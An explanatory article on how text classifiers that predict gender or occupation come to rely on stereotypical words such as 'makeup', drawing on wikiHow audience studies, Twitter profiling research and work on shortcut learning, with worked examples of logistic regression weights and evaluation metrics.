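# Gender-stereotypical shortcuts in text classifiers and how they change with the training data

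## Text classifiers and the gender labels they are trained on

A text classifier is a computer program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Other classifiers predict gender labels, such as whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, or whether the writer of a set of instructions meant them for men or for women. These classifiers are often right, partly because they rely on words conventionally associated with one gender, such as "makeup" or "nerd". But they tend to fail on people and texts that do not fit the convention, and this may not be apparent from their test scores. Retraining a classifier on newer texts can increase or decrease its reliance on these words.

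Some of the evidence comes from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides that its users write and edit together. *A Diachronic Analysis of Human and Model Predictions on Audience Gender* (Fanton, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) quotes an early and a revised passage about shoes from the wikiHow guide *Look Rich Without Being Rich (for Guys)*. The early passage includes the sentence "Most men think that having 2-3 pair of shoes is enough", followed by a statement in capitals that this is wrong. The revised passage begins "Get plenty of pairs of shoes and wear them in rotation". The advice is much the same, but the word "men" is gone. A classifier of intended readers gets instructions like these and has to predict the audience that the title names in brackets.

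### From words to a prediction

A person could write rules by hand, such as one that labels any text containing the word "beard" as for men. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) argue in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that such rules break easily when the data change and that features interact in ways people find hard to foresee. One can also ask a large language model for a label. The usual method is supervised learning, in which someone collects texts with their correct labels and an algorithm fits a function that maps texts to labels.

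Logistic regression is the simplest version in wide use. The program turns each text into a list of numbers, here the count $x_i$ of each word $i$ in its vocabulary. Training gives every word a weight $w_i$, positive if the word counts as evidence for one class and negative if it counts as evidence for the other, plus a constant $b$. For a new text the program adds up the weighted counts and squeezes the sum into a probability:

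$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad P(\text{men}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Above 0.5 the output is "for men", otherwise "for women".

As an invented example, suppose the weights are 1.5 for "men", −0.4 for "shoes", −0.3 for "wardrobe" and zero for every other word, and that $b$ is −0.2. The early shoe passage contains "men" once, "shoes" twice and "wardrobe" once, so $z = 1.5 - 0.8 - 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.2$ and the probability of "men" is 0.55. The revised passage contains "shoes" twice and neither of the other two words, so $z = -0.8 - 0.2 = -1.0$ and the probability falls to 0.27. The classifier now labels the guide as one for women, although it is the same guide for the same readers.

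Plain word counts ignore order, so "men" counts the same in "most men think" as in "unlike men". Counting pairs of neighbouring words captures a little of the order. In *How-to Guides for Specific Audiences*, Fanton, Falenska and Roth (2023) gave their logistic regression the 200 most common words and word pairs, excluding function words such as "the", and in some versions added measures of style and length. The method is convenient because anyone with the trained model can look up the weight of a word such as "makeup".

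Fine-tuned language models work differently. BERT and RoBERTa, the two that recur in this research, are neural networks with more than a hundred million adjustable numbers, called parameters. Their developers first trained them to fill in missing words in large amounts of ordinary text. The models split text into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer recomputes that vector using all the other tokens, so "men" ends up with different vectors in different sentences. A special token at the start of the text stands for no word. Its final vector serves as a summary of the text, and a small output layer uses it to compute the probability of each class. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task, usually for a handful of passes, and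 changes parameters throughout the network. *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling* (Chen, Roth and Falenska, 2024) used five passes.

A model like RoBERTa has no single weight for the word "makeup" that someone could look up. It also limits the length of its input, so Fanton and colleagues cut every guide after 512 tokens in their 2023 study. The median guide for men was 682 words long, so the model never received the end of most guides for men.

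### Splitting the data and scoring the result

A classifier with enough parameters can reproduce the labels of its training texts almost perfectly and still do badly on new texts. Researchers therefore divide their labelled texts into a training set for fitting the model, a development set for comparing settings, and a test set held back for the final score. The development set cannot also serve as the test set, because the chosen settings may have scored well on it by chance. In 2025 experiments, Fanton and colleagues split 1,202 wikiHow guides into 961 for training, 120 for development and 121 for testing.

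The most obvious score is accuracy, the share of texts with a correct prediction. It is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. A Wellesley College lecture gives the example of a classifier meant to find passages about smell in literature. If it labels every paragraph "not about smell", it is 99.99% accurate but useless. The imbalance is smaller in the wikiHow guides, but with 993 for women and 209 for men, a program that always answers "women" is still right 83% of the time.

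Precision and recall look at one class at a time. Precision for the class "men" is the share of the texts labelled "men" that really are for men. Recall is the share of the texts for men that the classifier labelled "men". Write $TP_c$ for the texts correctly labelled as class $c$ (true positives), $FP_c$ for those wrongly labelled as $c$ (false positives), and $FN_c$ for those of class $c$ that got another label (false negatives). Then

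$$P_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c}, \qquad R_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c}, \qquad F1_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes:

$$\text{macro } F1 = \frac{F1_{\text{women}} + F1_{\text{men}}}{2}$$

The small class counts for as much as the large one, which is why both wikiHow studies report this score.

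The 2023 test set contained 94 guides for women and 14 for men. The table compares the program that always answers "women" with a hypothetical classifier that correctly labels 7 of the 14 guides for men but mislabels 10 of the guides for women.

| | Accuracy | F1, women | F1, men | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "women" | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Finds half of the men's guides | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

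The second classifier has lower accuracy than the first but a much higher macro F1. The macro F1 ranking is the right one, since the first classifier does not distinguish between the classes. Fanton and colleagues also report 0.47 for their majority baseline, so a macro F1 of about 0.47 on this task indicates no skill.

However, the test set has so few guides for men that the score is unstable. If the hypothetical classifier found one more of them, its macro F1 would rise by nearly 0.03. A difference of that size between two models on this test set is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

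### Where the gender labels come from

Every number above is calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct. In gender research, labels come from at least three sources and record different things depending on the source.

Some gender labels come from what writers report about themselves. Chen and colleagues used social-media conversations from a 2013 research competition and posts from a 2004 collection of blogs, where the bloggers had given their gender, age, industry and zodiac sign. Self-report is probably the best source available, but people do make things up online. Before training, the researchers removed conversations by authors who were pretending to be minors.

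The wikiHow label comes from the guide's title. In 2023 Fanton and colleagues searched a large collection of guides for titles that end in a group of people, such as "for Girls", "Women" or "for Guys", and sorted these endings into two audiences. A guide without such an ending gets no label. The label records the writer's intended audience, not who wrote the guide or who reads it. It also mixes gender with age. In their counts, "Girls" and "for Girls" account for 654 guides and "Women" and "for Women" for only 69, while "Guys" and "Men" far outnumber "Boys". Some of the difference between the two classes may therefore come from the amount of advice for schoolchildren in one of them. The scheme more or less breaks down on some titles, such as "Deal With Wanting to Be a Woman (for Men)" in the 2025 data, which is labelled "men".

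Researchers assign gender labels to biographies based on pronouns. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 short professional biographies from the web and treated "she" or "he" as the person's likely self-identified gender, because people typically write such texts about themselves in the third person. They add that they cannot be sure of this for any given biography. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), which uses the same kind of data, treats the pronouns as a substitute for self-identification, which nobody had collected. This more cautious reading seems right, because a pronoun in a biography shows how the writer chose to refer to the person, and the writer may have been an employer.

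All of these datasets use only two gender labels. Fanton and colleagues explain that they had too little data on any other group, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concede that a binary scheme erases the people who do not fit it. With two classes, the probability of "women" is one minus the probability of "men", so a classifier trained on these labels will always assign a text by or for a non-binary person to one of the two, possibly with high confidence.

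### Gender as the answer and gender as the clue

In the wikiHow and blog studies, the classifier predicts gender, partly from stereotypical words. It learns to use a word like "makeup" as a clue because the word is more frequent in one class of training texts than in the other. It may then mislabel a guide for men that mentions skincare, or a woman's blog about video games.

In the biography studies, the label is an occupation rather than a gender, and the classifier should not need gender to predict it. But if most surgeons in the training data are men, the word "she" lowers the odds of "surgeon", even though it has no bearing on whether somebody operates on patients. A fair classifier would give the same answer for two biographies that differ only in their pronouns. No equally simple test exists when gender is the label, because some gendered words are informative about it. For example,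 a classifier can reasonably use the word "guys" when a guide addresses its readers that way.

The two arrangements also cause different harms. Programs that predict an author's gender are useful to social scientists, who may have millions of posts and no information about who wrote them. Chen and colleagues list forensics, the detection of online abuse and marketing as further uses. These programs may profile authors without their consent, and even a correct guess can then breach their privacy. A wrong guess can leave people feeling excluded and damage their confidence. In a forensic case, it could presumably also lead investigators to the wrong suspect.

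Researchers have so far used classifiers that predict a text's intended readers mainly to study how guides for women and for men differ. The classifiers could themselves do harm if someone used them to judge whether machine-written instructions suit women, because a text might then score higher for mentioning makeup.

Occupation classifiers come closest to decisions about people's livelihoods. Recruiters who search the web for candidates must work out what each person does for a living, and software could do this for them. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested a logistic regression that used only which words occur in a biography, not how often. It correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, which are its recall figures for each gender. A recruiter who relied on this classifier would miss nearly half of the female surgeons.

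## When a gendered word counts as a shortcut

A classifier of wikiHow guides can use "guys" to recognise guides for men and "makeup" to recognise guides for women. "Guys" can name the intended readers, whereas "makeup" names a product that writers mention more often to women. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual test sets but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. "If the guide mentions makeup, answer women" is such a rule, and the word it depends on is a shortcut feature.

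### Predictive words and shortcuts

More exactly, a shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not express what people want the label to capture, so it can fail on other data. The first part is a matter of counting. A word $f$ predicts the label "women" if guides containing it are for women more or less often than guides in general:

$$P(\text{women} \mid f) \neq P(\text{women})$$

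The second part is a judgement about meaning, which counting can't settle. A rough test is to imagine a text that contains the word but has the opposite label. A guide for men that mentions makeup is unusual but coherent, while one that addresses its readers as "girls" is a mistake or a joke. Only the habits of some group of writers connect "makeup" to the label, so a classifier that relies on the word may fail on text by writers with other habits.

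Suppose "makeup" occurred in 20% of the 993 wikiHow guides for women and 2% of the 209 guides for men, which is about 199 guides for women and 4 for men. A rule that labels every guide mentioning makeup as written for women would then be right 98% of the time, but wrong about every guide for men that mentions it. On a website for actors, where 60% of the guides for either audience might mention makeup, the word wouldn't help predict the audience, but a classifier trained on wikiHow would still count it as evidence that a guide is for women.

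A word can be a shortcut in this sense even if no classifier uses it. A classifier's reliance on the word is how much its output depends on that word, and researchers have to measure this separately.

It is sometimes unclear whether a predictive feature is a shortcut. In 2023, Fanton and colleagues classified guides as written for kids or for teenagers. A classifier that used only the guide's length reached a macro F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.34 for always predicting the more common class. Length looks like a shortcut because a guide for kids can be long, but writers may keep a guide short because children will read it, in which case its length reflects the audience.

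A leaked label is a different problem, in which the answer itself stays in the input, as would happen if someone forgot to remove "(for Girls)" from a wikiHow title. Biographies are a subtler case. Their gender labels come from the pronouns, so a gender classifier that receives the pronouns only has to rediscover the labelling rule. A leaked label passes the test of the imagined text because it means exactly what the label means, but the classifier learns nothing from it about texts that lack it.

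Topic words name what a text is about, and some of them are arguably legitimate evidence of its audience. wikiHow has two versions of *Recognize Chlamydia Symptoms*, one for men and one for women. Fanton and colleagues found that they share most of their wording and differ mainly in the names of body parts. This difference belongs in the guides because the symptoms depend on the reader's body (though the match between body and audience fails for some transgender readers). Other topic words only reflect which guides people happened to write. In *On Shortcuts and Biases*, Fanton and Roth (2024) grouped the English guides by content and found that a group about hairstyles contained 8% of the guides for men but only 1% of those for women. In this collection, a word like "comb" is therefore a clue to male readers, contrary to the stereotype.

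The hairstyle guides show why a shortcut is different from a social stereotype. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) explains that a stereotype is a set of beliefs people hold about the members of a group. A shortcut here is a relation between a dataset and a label, although psychologists also call stereotypes "cognitive shortcuts". Either can exist without the other. "Wasn't" was one of the strongest clues to a female audience in the 2023 wikiHow study, though few people would think of it as a feminine word. "Pink" is stereotypical even in a corpus where it occurs equally often in both classes.

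Stereotypes also cover more than personality. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar divide them into four components, following a scheme from social psychology: personality traits, attitudes and beliefs, overt behaviour, and physical appearance. They compared two collections of sentences used to score language models for gender stereotypes, one mostly about traits and the other mostly about behaviour. Across a set of models, the scores from the two collections correlated at only 0.33. The correlation rose to 0.67 after the researchers repaired faulty sentences and balanced the components. A list of stereotypical words can have the same problem, since one limited to character adjectives would leave out "makeup" and "skirt".

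### Four kinds of gendered cue

Gendered cues in text fall roughly into four kinds. Group terms, such as "girls" and "men", name a gender group directly. Grammatical gender appears in the adjectives and articles of languages such as Italian. Topic words name the subject of the text. Stereotypical attributes are words for traits, objects or activities conventionally associated with one gender, such as "pink" or "nerd". The last two overlap, because "makeup" can be the topic of one guide and a passing detail in another.

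Fine-tuned classifiers use several of these at once. Fanton and Roth calculated attribution scores, which measure how much each word contributed to a prediction, for the English guides and averaged them. "Girl" contributed 0.111 towards "women", "makeup" 0.024 and "pink" 0.015. "Men" contributed 0.031 towards "men", "gentleman" 0.003 and "nerd" 0.001. The group terms had more influence, but the stereotypical attributes had some even when group terms were available.

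Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. The table applies the definition to three tasks.

| Kind of cue | Whom is the guide for? | Who wrote the text? | What is the person's occupation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group term ("girls", "men") | Not a shortcut if it addresses the reader | Not a shortcut if the writer applies it to themselves | Shortcut |
| Grammatical gender ("sicura", "sicuro") | Not a shortcut if it agrees with the reader | Not a shortcut if it agrees with the writer | Shortcut |
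| Topic word ("vagina", "comb", "surgery") | Shortcut, unless the advice depends on the reader's body | Usually a shortcut | Not a shortcut if it names the work |
| Stereotypical attribute ("makeup", "nerd") | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut, unless it names the work, as for a makeup artist |

The conditions in the table matter because a group term can name somebody other than the reader. In *Deal With Wanting to Be a Woman (for Men)*, the word "woman" names what the reader wants to be. Fanton and colleagues (2025) report that both the classifiers and the human raters judged two passages from this guide to be for women. According to the wikiHow label, this is an error, and the group term is the likely cause, though one could argue that the raters' judgment fits the readers better than the label does.

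Shortcuts are harder to identify in a fourth task, where the classifier decides whether a sentence expresses a gender stereotype or contradicts one. Jeyaraj and Delany (2024) trained BERT to do this in *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*. The classifier needs the gendered word, because baking fits the stereotype if "she" does it and contradicts it if "he" does. The word becomes a shortcut if the classifier uses it alone, without the activity. Their classifier correctly labelled a sentence about a woman who liked to bake all day as stereotypical, but it wrongly gave the same label to "She is outside doing yard work". Across their three datasets, gendered words also made up a larger share of the most influential words when the classifier predicted "stereotype" than when it predicted the opposite.

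### "Makeup", "girlfriend" and "sicura"

The 2023 study lists "cute" and "makeup" among the strongest features for guides for women, and gives an example from a guide called *Look Cute*. By the definition, "makeup" is a shortcut even in that guide, where it leads to the right answer. Whether a word is a shortcut depends on what connects it to the label, so it does not change from one prediction to the next.

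The same study includes a small test of whether such words only reflect the topic, which could be a defence of the classifier. Sixteen of the held-out guides had a counterpart in the training set with the same title but the opposite audience, so the topic alone could not give the answer. The classifier that combined content, style and length still got 12 of them right. Fanton and colleagues suspect that superficial features typical of the wrong audience caused the other four errors. Sixteen guides are too few for a firm conclusion, but the classifier had evidently learned more than a list of topics.

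"Girlfriend" is an odder case. It is a group term because it names a woman, yet the 2025 study found it among the most influential words for *male* readers, and "boyfriend" among those for female readers. The word points to "men" only if we assume that somebody with a girlfriend is a man. The 2023 logistic regression used "hers" in the same way, for example in a sentence about moving your hand towards hers. "Girlfriend" is a shortcut because a guide for women can also mention the reader's girlfriend, and the resulting errors mostly affect gay, lesbian and bisexual readers.

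Italian adjectives take different endings depending on whom they describe. Advice to be sure of yourself contains "sicura" if the reader is a woman and "sicuro" if the reader is a man. Fanton and Roth found that a classifier of Italian guides associated "sicura" with female readers and "sicuro" with male readers. They call grammatical gender a shortcut, but by the definition used here, this is only partly right. An adjective that agrees with the reader indicates the intended audience about as directly as "girls" does. "Sicuro" is somewhat weaker evidence than "sicura", because Italian also uses the masculine for mixed groups and for people whose gender the writer does not know. The clear shortcuts are "una" and "la", the feminine words for "a" and "the", which were also among the top words for female readers. They agree with the noun that follows, so a shirt is "la camicia" no matter who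 wears it.

Fanton and Roth's description makes more sense given their purpose, which was to find out how the advice for the two audiences differs. A classifier that uses the ending of "sicura" can identify the audience correctly without learning any difference in the advice. So the same cue can be legitimate for sorting guides by audience but a shortcut for studying them. Fanton and Roth propose that future work remove stereotypes from the guides but keep group terms that help to address an audience, which is close to the distinction in the definition.

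### What people believe and how people write

It is easy to confuse whether a word is stereotypical, which depends on what people believe, with whether it predicts gender, which depends on how people write. A few studies have separated the two.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) measures only beliefs about gender. It uses 316 physical descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", of which 170 came from language models, 50 from people describing pictures, and 96 from novels. A total of 304 raters in the United States gave 14,706 ratings of how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has the attribute. Each rater judged a given attribute for only one gender, so nobody compared the genders directly. For 53% of the attributes, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the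 others. Deleting the word "man" from a description therefore does not make it neutral if it still mentions a chiseled jawline.

The relationship between the ratings for women and men depended heavily on the source of the descriptions. A high rating for women usually went with a low rating for men among descriptions that people had written (a correlation of −0.61), but the correlation was positive, at 0.27, among those from novels. Wan and colleagues also asked 16 language models the same question, and the correlations between their answers and the human ratings ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. The models avoided the ends of the scale, and some tended to decline questions about a non-binary person.

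None of these ratings measures how often people write "chiseled jawline" about a man. Wan and colleagues partly addressed this by training a model to predict the ratings and applying it to character descriptions in 100 works of fiction from before 1923. Descriptions of male characters scored higher for men, and those of female characters scored higher for women. Present-day beliefs therefore match usage to some extent, at least in old fiction.

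Carpenter, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"*, compared people's beliefs about how men and women write with how they actually write, using the same tweets for both. They collected 100 tweets from each of 3,000 Twitter users, half of them women, who had stated their gender in other public profiles. Nine raters per user each saw 20 of these tweets and guessed whether the user was male or female. The raters were right 75.7% of the time. For every word, the researchers then calculated its correlation with the share of raters who guessed a given gender and its correlation with the user's actual gender. The table gives the results for some of the words that misled raters most.

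| Word | Gender that raters inferred | Correlation with raters' guesses | Correlation with actual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | Female | 0.335 | 0.252 |
| "cute" | Female | 0.239 | 0.204 |
| "sports" | Male | 0.154 | 0.086 |
| "Ebola" | Male | 0.081 | 0.006 |
| "research" | Male | 0.055 | −0.005 |

Women did write "cute" more often, but the raters treated it as a somewhat stronger sign of gender than it was. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that most errors exaggerate true differences. They include "research" among those differences, but in their own figures neither "research" nor "Ebola" has a detectable link to the writer's gender. The table also overstates how much raters exaggerate in general, because the researchers chose its words for their association with wrong guesses. Even the real differences are small. The correlation of 0.204 for "cute" means that use of the word accounts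 for about 4% of the variation in gender.

People apparently use gendered words for other guesses too. In another part of the study, raters guessed whether Twitter users were liberal or conservative. The researchers had no gender labels for these users, so they estimated gender from the tweets. A more feminine estimate correlated at 0.14 with actually being liberal and at 0.21 with being judged liberal by raters.

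Unlike these raters, a classifier trained on self-reported gender fits its weights to how people write, so it should not rely on "research" unless one gender happens to use the word more in the training sample. A classifier trained on the raters' guesses would learn their exaggerations too.

Even with correct labels, a classifier can misclassify people who write in an unexpected way. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, built an online game in which players guessed the sex and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets each. Annotators had established the correct answers from the users' profiles on several websites. The players made 41,989 usable guesses, about 210 per user, and the majority guess was right for 84% of the users. A logistic regression on word counts was right for 69%, about the same as the average regular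 player.

One of the users was a 16-year-old boy whose tweets contained hearts and affectionate messages. Of 181 players, 77% took him for a girl. He talked mostly with female friends on Twitter, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest he had adapted his style to theirs. The researchers argue that models trained on such data "learn stereotypical behaviour" and work badly for anyone who does not conform to it.

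Their counts support this more strongly than they point out. The crowd misjudged 32 users and the classifier 62, with 21 users in both groups. If the errors were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 10. The classifier was wrong about 66% of the users whom the crowd misjudged and only 24% of the others. It had no access to the players' guesses, so the overlap must come from the tweets. The overlap does not show which words were responsible. Well over half of the users were under 20, so the figures may not hold for adults.

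### Whether a correct prediction excuses the shortcut

All this bears on a disagreement about stereotypical words that predict correctly. The argument that relying on them is a fault anyway goes roughly like this:

1. People who use the classifier want to know whom a text is for, or who wrote it. They do not want to know how well the text fits a convention.
2. A stereotypical word is direct evidence only of the fit with the convention.
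3. A classifier that relies on the word will therefore tend to give the same answer for two texts that share it, even if their correct labels differ.
4. Texts whose labels contradict their stereotypical words do exist, and they come mainly from, or are meant mainly for, people who do not fit the convention.
5. A classifier that is systematically wrong about such people has a fault, even if it is right about most others.

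The conclusion also applies to correct predictions, because the same rule produces both the correct answers and the errors. A classifier that labels a guide for women correctly because it mentions makeup would mislabel a guide for men containing the same sentence.

A serious objection to premise 2 is that the classifier is only using a real regularity, since a word associated with a convention can still be indirect evidence about a person. Women write "cute" more often than men, and guides for women presumably mention makeup more often than guides for men. A classifier that ignored these facts would make more mistakes overall, and it seems strange to call that an improvement.

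The usual reply has two parts. First, the regularity belongs to a particular corpus. Nguyen and colleagues warn that some researchers have found Twitter users of known gender among the followers of accounts such as those of sororities (clubs for female students). Those users may express their gender unusually strongly, so a word that predicts well among them may predict poorly in a more ordinary sample. Second, the overlap between the crowd's errors and the classifier's suggests that errors are not spread evenly. Someone like the 16-year-old boy can expect both people and programs to make the same mistake about him repeatedly.

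Someone could accept both points and still ask what the classifier should do with a text that contains no better evidence, such as 20 tweets whose only clues are hearts and "cute". It could leave the prediction open or report a probability near one half, which is about as much as those words justify. But many systems must give an answer, and dropping the stereotypical words may then just replace predictable errors with random ones. That is probably an improvement if a wrong answer harms the person concerned. It matters less if a social scientist only needs a rough count of male and female writers, provided the new texts resemble the training texts.

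The argument does not apply when researchers use a classifier to study the guides themselves. In that case, a large weight on "makeup" is a finding, and a classifier without it would be less informative.

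## How training makes a classifier depend on stereotypical words

A training algorithm adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled guides, and the classifier comes to depend on words that help reduce those errors. The algorithm has no information about what a word means or why a writer chose it. A classifier can therefore learn to associate "pink" with a female audience without anyone specifying that link.

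### From word frequencies to weights

Suppose a training set contains 500 guides for women and 500 for men, and that "pink" occurs in 50 of the guides for women and 10 of the guides for men. Take a logistic regression whose only feature $x$ is 1 if a guide contains "pink" and 0 if it does not. Solving the formula for $P(\text{men})$ for $z$ gives

$$z = \ln\frac{P(\text{men})}{P(\text{women})} = b + wx$$

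This quantity is the log-odds of "men". It is zero when the two audiences are equally likely and negative when women are more likely. The word "pink" changes it by the weight $w$.

Training starts with $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, so every guide has a probability of 0.5. Each guide that contains "pink" then pushes the weight in proportion to the error on that guide. The 50 guides for women each push by −0.5 and the 10 guides for men each push by +0.5, so the total is −20 and the weight falls. As it falls, the errors on the guides for women shrink and those on the guides for men grow. The pushes cancel out when the predicted probability $p$ satisfies

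$$10(1-p) = 50p, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

So the weight settles where the prediction for guides with "pink" equals the share of those guides that are for men. The constant $b$ does the same for the guides without the word, 490 of which are for men and 450 for women. The weight is the difference between the two log-odds:

$$w = \ln\frac{10}{50} - \ln\frac{490}{450} \approx -1.69$$

Any other word with the same counts would get the same weight, whether it was "girls", "pink" or "wasn't".

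When the vocabulary contains several words, each word's weight depends on the errors that remain after the other words are taken into account. Suppose half of the guides for women contain "girls" and none of the guides for men do. "Girls" soon gets a large weight, the predictions for those 250 guides become almost perfect, and the guides then have little further effect on the weights. But the other 250 guides for women contain no group term, so "pink" still reduces the errors on them. If 10% of these guides mention "pink", its weight again ends up at −1.69. This may be why "makeup" and "pink" had some influence in Fanton and Roth's classifier even though "girl" was available.

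The result changes if the two words often occur together. In the extreme case, every guide for women that mentions "pink" also contains "girls". Among the guides without "girls", all ten mentions of "pink" are in guides for men, so the weight of "pink" shifts towards men. A weight can therefore have the opposite sign from the one expected from the raw counts. Most programs also penalise large weights, which reduces the weights of rare words in particular.

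### Which words predict the label, and which of them matter

A word that occurs in a single guide points to one audience 100% of the time, so shares alone are a poor guide to which words are predictive. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that also takes the number of occurrences into account. Let $n$ be the number of occurrences of a word, $\hat{p}$ the share of them in texts with a given label, and $p_0$ the share to expect if the word carried no information. Then

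$$z^* = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

In the invented example, with "pink" counted once per guide, $\hat{p}$ for "women" is 50/60, $p_0$ is 0.5 and $z^*$ is 5.2. If the word occurred in only five guides for women and one for men, the share would be the same but $z^*$ would be 1.6. Testing thousands of words will produce some high values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues used a threshold that rises with the size of the vocabulary. For 28,000 words and a significance level of 1%, $z^*$ has to exceed about 5, so "pink" is just above the threshold.

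In the real wikiHow collection, 83% of the guides are for women, so the base rate $p_0$ has to be 0.83. A word found in 50 guides for women and 10 for men would then be no clue to the audience's gender, because 50 out of 60 is also about 83%.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many words passed, including common ones like "for" and "to", the two strongest signs of "neither". The researchers then gave single words to a fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z^*$ and the 50 with the lowest. The predicted probability of the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. For a fine-tuned RoBERTa on a dataset with about a hundredth as many examples,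 the difference was only 2 points. Nobody uses these models on one-word texts, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect inside a full sentence may be different.

They also give a simple account of where such words come from. If "pink" would otherwise be equally common in guides for both audiences, but writers discard a fraction $r$ of the guides for men that mention it, then the share of the remaining "pink" guides that are for women is $1/(2-r)$. If writers discard four out of five, the share is 0.83, as in the invented example. Collecting more guides from the same writers increases $n$ and $z^*$ but leaves the share at 0.83, so the correlation becomes easier to detect but no weaker.

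More controversially, Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, *every* correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews, which usually goes with praise but can also be negated or sarcastic. A competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that a system built only to sort reviews accurately may as well use the correlation.

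Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating words like "amazing" and "pizza" alike. If most reviewers enjoy pizza, both words predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the opinion, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein then uses a small artificial grammar to show that single words carry no information about the label only if writers balance everything exactly, including how often they negate positive and negative adjectives. Almost every word in a real dataset will therefore correlate with the label to some extent, and telling which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the task.

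Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer two measures that help distinguish words a model should ignore from words it needs. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word in a text would change the text's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding that word to a text with a different label would give it the original label. A director's name in a film review is low on both, and a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the words around it.

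A group term that addresses the reader has high necessity and "makeup" has low necessity, which fits the definition of a shortcut feature. Eisenstein's objection therefore seems right for this task, but the test is still useful for listing words that a person can then judge.

### Associations from pretraining

A logistic regression starts with every weight at zero, and the weight of a word that never occurs in the training guides stays at zero. Fine-tuning a language model instead starts from word vectors that already reflect how people used words in the pretraining text, including some gendered usage.

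An older case study, *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022), followed these associations as they formed in an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The researchers trained the network in 40 passes through about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and saved copies along the way. For each copy, they trained a simple classifier to separate the network's vectors for words like "he" and "son" from those for words like "she" and "daughter". The classifier was right about 85% of the time after the network's first pass and 93% after its third. Much of the gender information also became concentrated in a single number within each vector. After four passes, that number alone gave an accuracy of about 90%.

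The researchers then looked at 54 occupations with gender-neutral names. Both "nurse" and "receptionist" ended up with a strong female association, but "nurse" acquired it sooner. It occurred 783 times in the text, compared with 66 for "receptionist", and was more likely to appear near words like "she". Early in training, an occupation's frequency was the best predictor of how gendered its vector was. Later, frequency mattered less, and the gender associations in the vectors correlated with the actual proportions of men and women in each occupation in the United States, at about 0.4. The network had no access to labour statistics, so it must have learned this pattern from the text.

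This LSTM was tiny by current standards, and a classifier doesn't necessarily rely on an association just because the underlying language model contains it. But the association can make that reliance easier to learn. If the vectors of "makeup" and "girls" are already similar, fine-tuning on guides that contain "girls" could also change the predictions for guides that contain "makeup", even if "makeup" is rare in the training set.

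### Why easy cues win

Often several cues predict the training labels equally well. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that the cue a model uses depends on how easily a classifier can extract each cue from the model's vectors and how many training examples show the shortcut failing.

Researchers first trained a network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, while the true rule varied. When the true rule was the presence of the number 1, the network learned to ignore the 2 once 0.1% of the training sequences contained a 2 without a 1. When the true rule was that the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the sequences contained a 2 but broke the rule. The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models on 20 sets of grammatical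 and ungrammatical sentences. The easier the true cue was to extract compared with the shortcut, the fewer such counterexamples BERT needed to stop relying on the shortcut (a rank correlation of −0.82). The researchers note that this does not prove that ease of extraction causes a model to rely on one cue over the other.

Both factors favour stereotypical words in the wikiHow task. A single word like "makeup" is easy to detect, whereas working out whom a guide addresses can require combining evidence from several sentences. Guides for men that mention makeup would be counterexamples, but they are rare, which is also why the word is predictive.

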